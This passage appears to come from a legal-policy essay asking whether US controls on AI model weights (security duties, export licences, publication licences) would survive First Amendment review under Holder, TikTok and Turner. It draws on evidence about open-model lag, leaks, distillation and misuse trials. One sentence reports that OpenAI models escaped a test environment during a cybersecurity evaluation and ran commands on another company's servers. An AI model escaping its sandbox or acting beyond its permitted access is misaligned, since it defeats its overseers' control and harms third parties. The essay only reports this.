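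The Court deferred on the facts but not on the meaning of the First Amendment. It also stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech and covered only a limited number of listed groups, which could challenge their listing in court. A company that shipped weights to a listed foreign military laboratory would be in much the same position as the plaintiffs. But a developer who posts weights publicly is acting independently, and the majority expressly declined to suggest that a ban on independent speech would survive, even if the speech benefited terrorists.

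In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing a sale of TikTok. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's fear that China would collect data on 170 million Americans was unrelated to the content of their videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court required only that Congress's prediction be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. TikTok also objected that the law spared other apps that collect as much data, and that milder measures would work. The Court answered that Congress may address a problem piece by piece and, under intermediate scrutiny, need not choose the mildest measure.

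The justices called their holding in *TikTok* narrow. Congress had passed the law by large majorities, after officials spent years negotiating with the company. The Court relied on the public record and ignored the government's classified evidence. Officials defending a control on weights might want to rely on secret tests of what a model can do. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional problems because the other side cannot rebut it.

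The *TikTok* opinion cites *Holder* as an example of a law that regulates speech "based on its function or purpose", in contrast to the neutral law before the Court. This is a problem for government lawyers who defend a control on weights by saying that it targets function. They must explain whether the control targets something a model does to a machine, such as breaking into a computer, or a function of speech, such as teaching a person a skill. *Holder* treated a ban on such teaching as content-based.

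The case that best helps challengers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), in which cable companies objected to a law that made them carry local broadcast stations. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and agreed that preserving free local television was important. But four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. Nobody had offered evidence that any station had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue because a cable system dropped it. The Court sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months gathering more facts. In its second *Turner* decision (1997), the Court upheld the rules on the fuller record.

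In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit quoted the 1994 passage about real harms, so at least one appeals court has thought it relevant to export controls on code. The passage conflicts less with *Holder* than it may seem to, because the four justices also called for substantial deference to Congress's predictions. The government needs less proof when national security is at stake, but it still needs a record. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026, it had no congressional findings about those models to rely on. If someone had challenged the letter in time, Commerce could have filed sworn statements, as the State Department did in *Holder*.

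### How long secrecy keeps an ability out of public hands

A court would want to know whether the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by years or by much less, because preventing closed weights from being stolen or published delays access to their capabilities only until open-weight models catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index and uses it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Its *Open-weight models* also describes an index for hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates the lag from another general index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British government's estimate for cyber capabilities.

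| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | General ability of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 (as reported) | Cyber ability (Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

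The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would really be nearly eight. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number because it hides which abilities the open models have. In court, the government would need evidence about cyberattacks to defend a rule aimed at them. The lags in the table are mostly longer for cyber abilities than for general ones, which helps the government.

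The leading open models are also Chinese, so an American rule on publication doesn't apply to them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

### Theft and copying

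The best-documented leaks of weights came from people who had received them legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models. There appears to be no public record of a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading American model, although such a theft might well stay secret.

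Attempts to steal related secrets are easier to find. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. The files he took described chips and data-centre systems, not weights, but an employee who can copy one kind of file may be able to copy another. Hackers also have better tools than before. Truth on the Market recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models then ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models.

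There is more evidence of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable "at industrial scale", as Truth on the Market summarises it.

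A judge should treat that last allegation carefully. Ordinary customers could use Fable from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left fewer than three weeks of public access, which might be enough time for a late stage of training but hardly enough to build a whole model. Moonshot could also have gained access in some other way. The government would have to explain the timing, preferably with evidence it could show in open court.

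Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't help the government defend a control on weights. The allegation is that Moonshot obtained answers through deceptive accounts and used restricted chips in Thailand. It could have done both even if the weights had been locked, transfers had required a licence and American open releases had been banned.

### What access to a model adds to misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and a good plan falls far short of a weapon. But a comparison of people with and without a model is the kind of evidence *Turner* calls for.

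That August, OpenAI ran a test that is more relevant to a publication licence, because it measured how much a release would add to what was already public. Anthropic had compared its model with the internet alone. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered to the public, and it raised biological ability slightly at most compared with other open models. OpenAI had an interest in that result, since it wanted to release the model.

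Both trials used models far weaker than today's, so neither shows that a new release would be safe. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This shows that the harm is real, but the hackers were using a hosted model. Anthropic noticed them and closed their accounts, which nobody could have done if they had been running downloaded weights.

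*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking that as proof of safety. A challenger would compare this record with *Turner*, where no station had failed. The government would answer, citing *Holder*, that it need not wait for an attack before passing a preventive law. The government has the stronger argument when one attack could kill many people, provided it can explain how the model would help someone carry it out.

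### A duty to guard closed weights

The security duty is easy to defend even if it burdens speech. Its purpose is to prevent theft, which is unrelated to any idea in the file, so intermediate scrutiny would apply. The burden is slight because the developer can still publish whatever it likes, though strict access rules may slow a joint project with outside researchers.

The evidence of a threat is good enough. Model weights have leaked, employees have stolen related secrets, and a thief who took a leading model would have cyber capabilities roughly half a year ahead of the best public models. Under *TikTok*, the duty to secure weights could survive the objection that it does nothing about distillation, because it still prevents theft of the weights.

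A badly drafted duty could still be too broad. If a legislature required laboratories to protect every closed model against the world's best spy agencies, small laboratories would pay heavily to guard models weaker than ones anyone can download. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. The same exemption would make sense here, though a court applying intermediate scrutiny might not require it.

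### A licence to send closed weights abroad

Whether the transfer licence would survive depends largely on the reason officials give for it. A fear that a buyer will use the model to attack American networks, or will let someone steal the file, concerns conduct. But BIS also worried in 2025 about step-by-step instructions for making weapons, which concerns the content of a model's output. The government had a similar problem in *TikTok*, because it wanted to protect Americans' data but also feared that China would secretly change what they saw on the app. It won because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law just to protect the data. BIS could likewise state in its record that the risks of theft and cyberattacks were enough to justify its rule.

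The LLaMA and Mistral leaks support licensing better than any account of espionage does, because both began with authorised copies. Before a file leaves the country, licensing lets officials check how the recipient will store it and refuse a buyer with ties to a foreign army.

A worldwide requirement covers transfers that don't pose those dangers. Under the January 2025 rule, the bank in Warsaw would have faced a presumption of refusal even if it guarded the file well. A court might think this foolish and still uphold it, since a sale to a bank involves little speech. The university in São Paulo that needs the weights for a joint study has a much stronger case. An exception for secure research sites would resolve most of the university's objection. Without one, a court could find the rule unconstitutional as applied to the university, even if it upheld the rule for everyone else.

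Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying American AI to foreigners is futile. They say the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls. They also note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models.

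This argument is serious as policy but weak in court. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, and nobody knows how it would have changed without the chip controls. The OpenRouter figures show which models customers chose, perhaps for their low price, not what the strongest closed models can do. A foreign buyer who downloads GLM-5.3 still lacks the extra ability of a leading closed model. Judges who defer to officials on national security are unlikely to decide for themselves that this difference is worthless.

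### A licence to publish

Requiring a licence to publish weights raises a constitutional problem if the requirement is futile. Congress may address only part of a danger, but under *Turner* the rule must reduce that part. If the government refuses to let an American developer post a model no more capable than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, it stops the developer from publishing without denying an attacker any capability, because the attacker can download GLM-5.3 instead.

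The calculation changes if the developer wants to post a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the public would otherwise wait six or seven months for an open model of that ability, so refusing permission would delay attackers by about that long. Defenders could use the time to find and repair flaws in important software, though many would have to do so without the open model. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take longer than that.

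The government could plausibly ask for intermediate scrutiny of a cyber threshold, but a biology threshold would probably face strict scrutiny because it depends on what the model explains to people. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. A challenger would cite a 2025 study in which researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed dangerous biology from a model's training data. The finished model resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in, but it could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method is only a partial substitute for keeping the weights secret.

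Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They expect courts to allow a scheme for approving model releases, even if weights are speech, provided it has proper safeguards. They compare it to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The comparison helps show that regulators can test a complicated product before release, but it is a weaker answer to the constitutional objection, because a court that has decided that posting weights is speech won't treat the licence like one for an aeroplane.

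A control limited to models with cyber capabilities well above anything already public has a fair chance of surviving scrutiny if Congress enacts it with findings and provides for prompt review in court. A control based on biological capabilities would need better evidence than a small trial of written plans. A licence requirement for every large model would probably fail because it would stop releases that add no danger.

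### Compute or ability?

Training compute is the easier threshold to administer and to defend as neutral, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Intermediate scrutiny allows a rough measure, so compute is probably good enough for a security duty, where a mistake costs money, but probably not for a ban on publishing, where a mistake silences someone.

An ability test fits the danger better but is harder to apply fairly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60 on the index that yaroslavvb used, but an official could not tell from either score whether the model can break into a hospital's network. A general score could also change when somebody revises the index. The test would have to measure the named danger directly, for example by counting how many realistic networks a model can enter without expert help. Developers would need to know the pass mark in advance, and testers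 would need to remove the model's safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

Congress could use both measures, with a compute threshold for requiring tests and a permission requirement that depends on the results. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have to test it, but could publish it freely if it did no better than models already online. Small distilled models would be exempt unless the law also covered models trained on the answers of one that had failed the test. A court could uphold this design much more easily than either measure alone, because it requires permission only for the few releases for which the government has evidence.

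### The statute may come first

A judge may never reach the constitutional question, because federal courts usually avoid one if they can decide the case by interpreting a statute. Courts blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok on statutory grounds, and the Supreme Court ruled on the First Amendment question only after Congress had passed a new law. Even in *Holder*, the three dissenters would have avoided most of the constitutional conflict by reading the statute as not normally covering peaceful teaching.

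Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to block agencies that try to regulate AI releases under old laws. The doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Whether the doctrine applies with full force to national security remains disputed.

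The three controls also have different statutory bases. The Export Control Reform Act plainly covers the transfer of technology abroad, so BIS could probably restore a transfer licence immediately. A publication licence would face the dispute over informational materials. The security duty is the safest of the three under the First Amendment, but it has the weakest basis in export law when a company does not export its weights. BIS could attach storage conditions to exports, as it did in 2025, but the federal government would probably need a new law to make every leading developer guard its weights.
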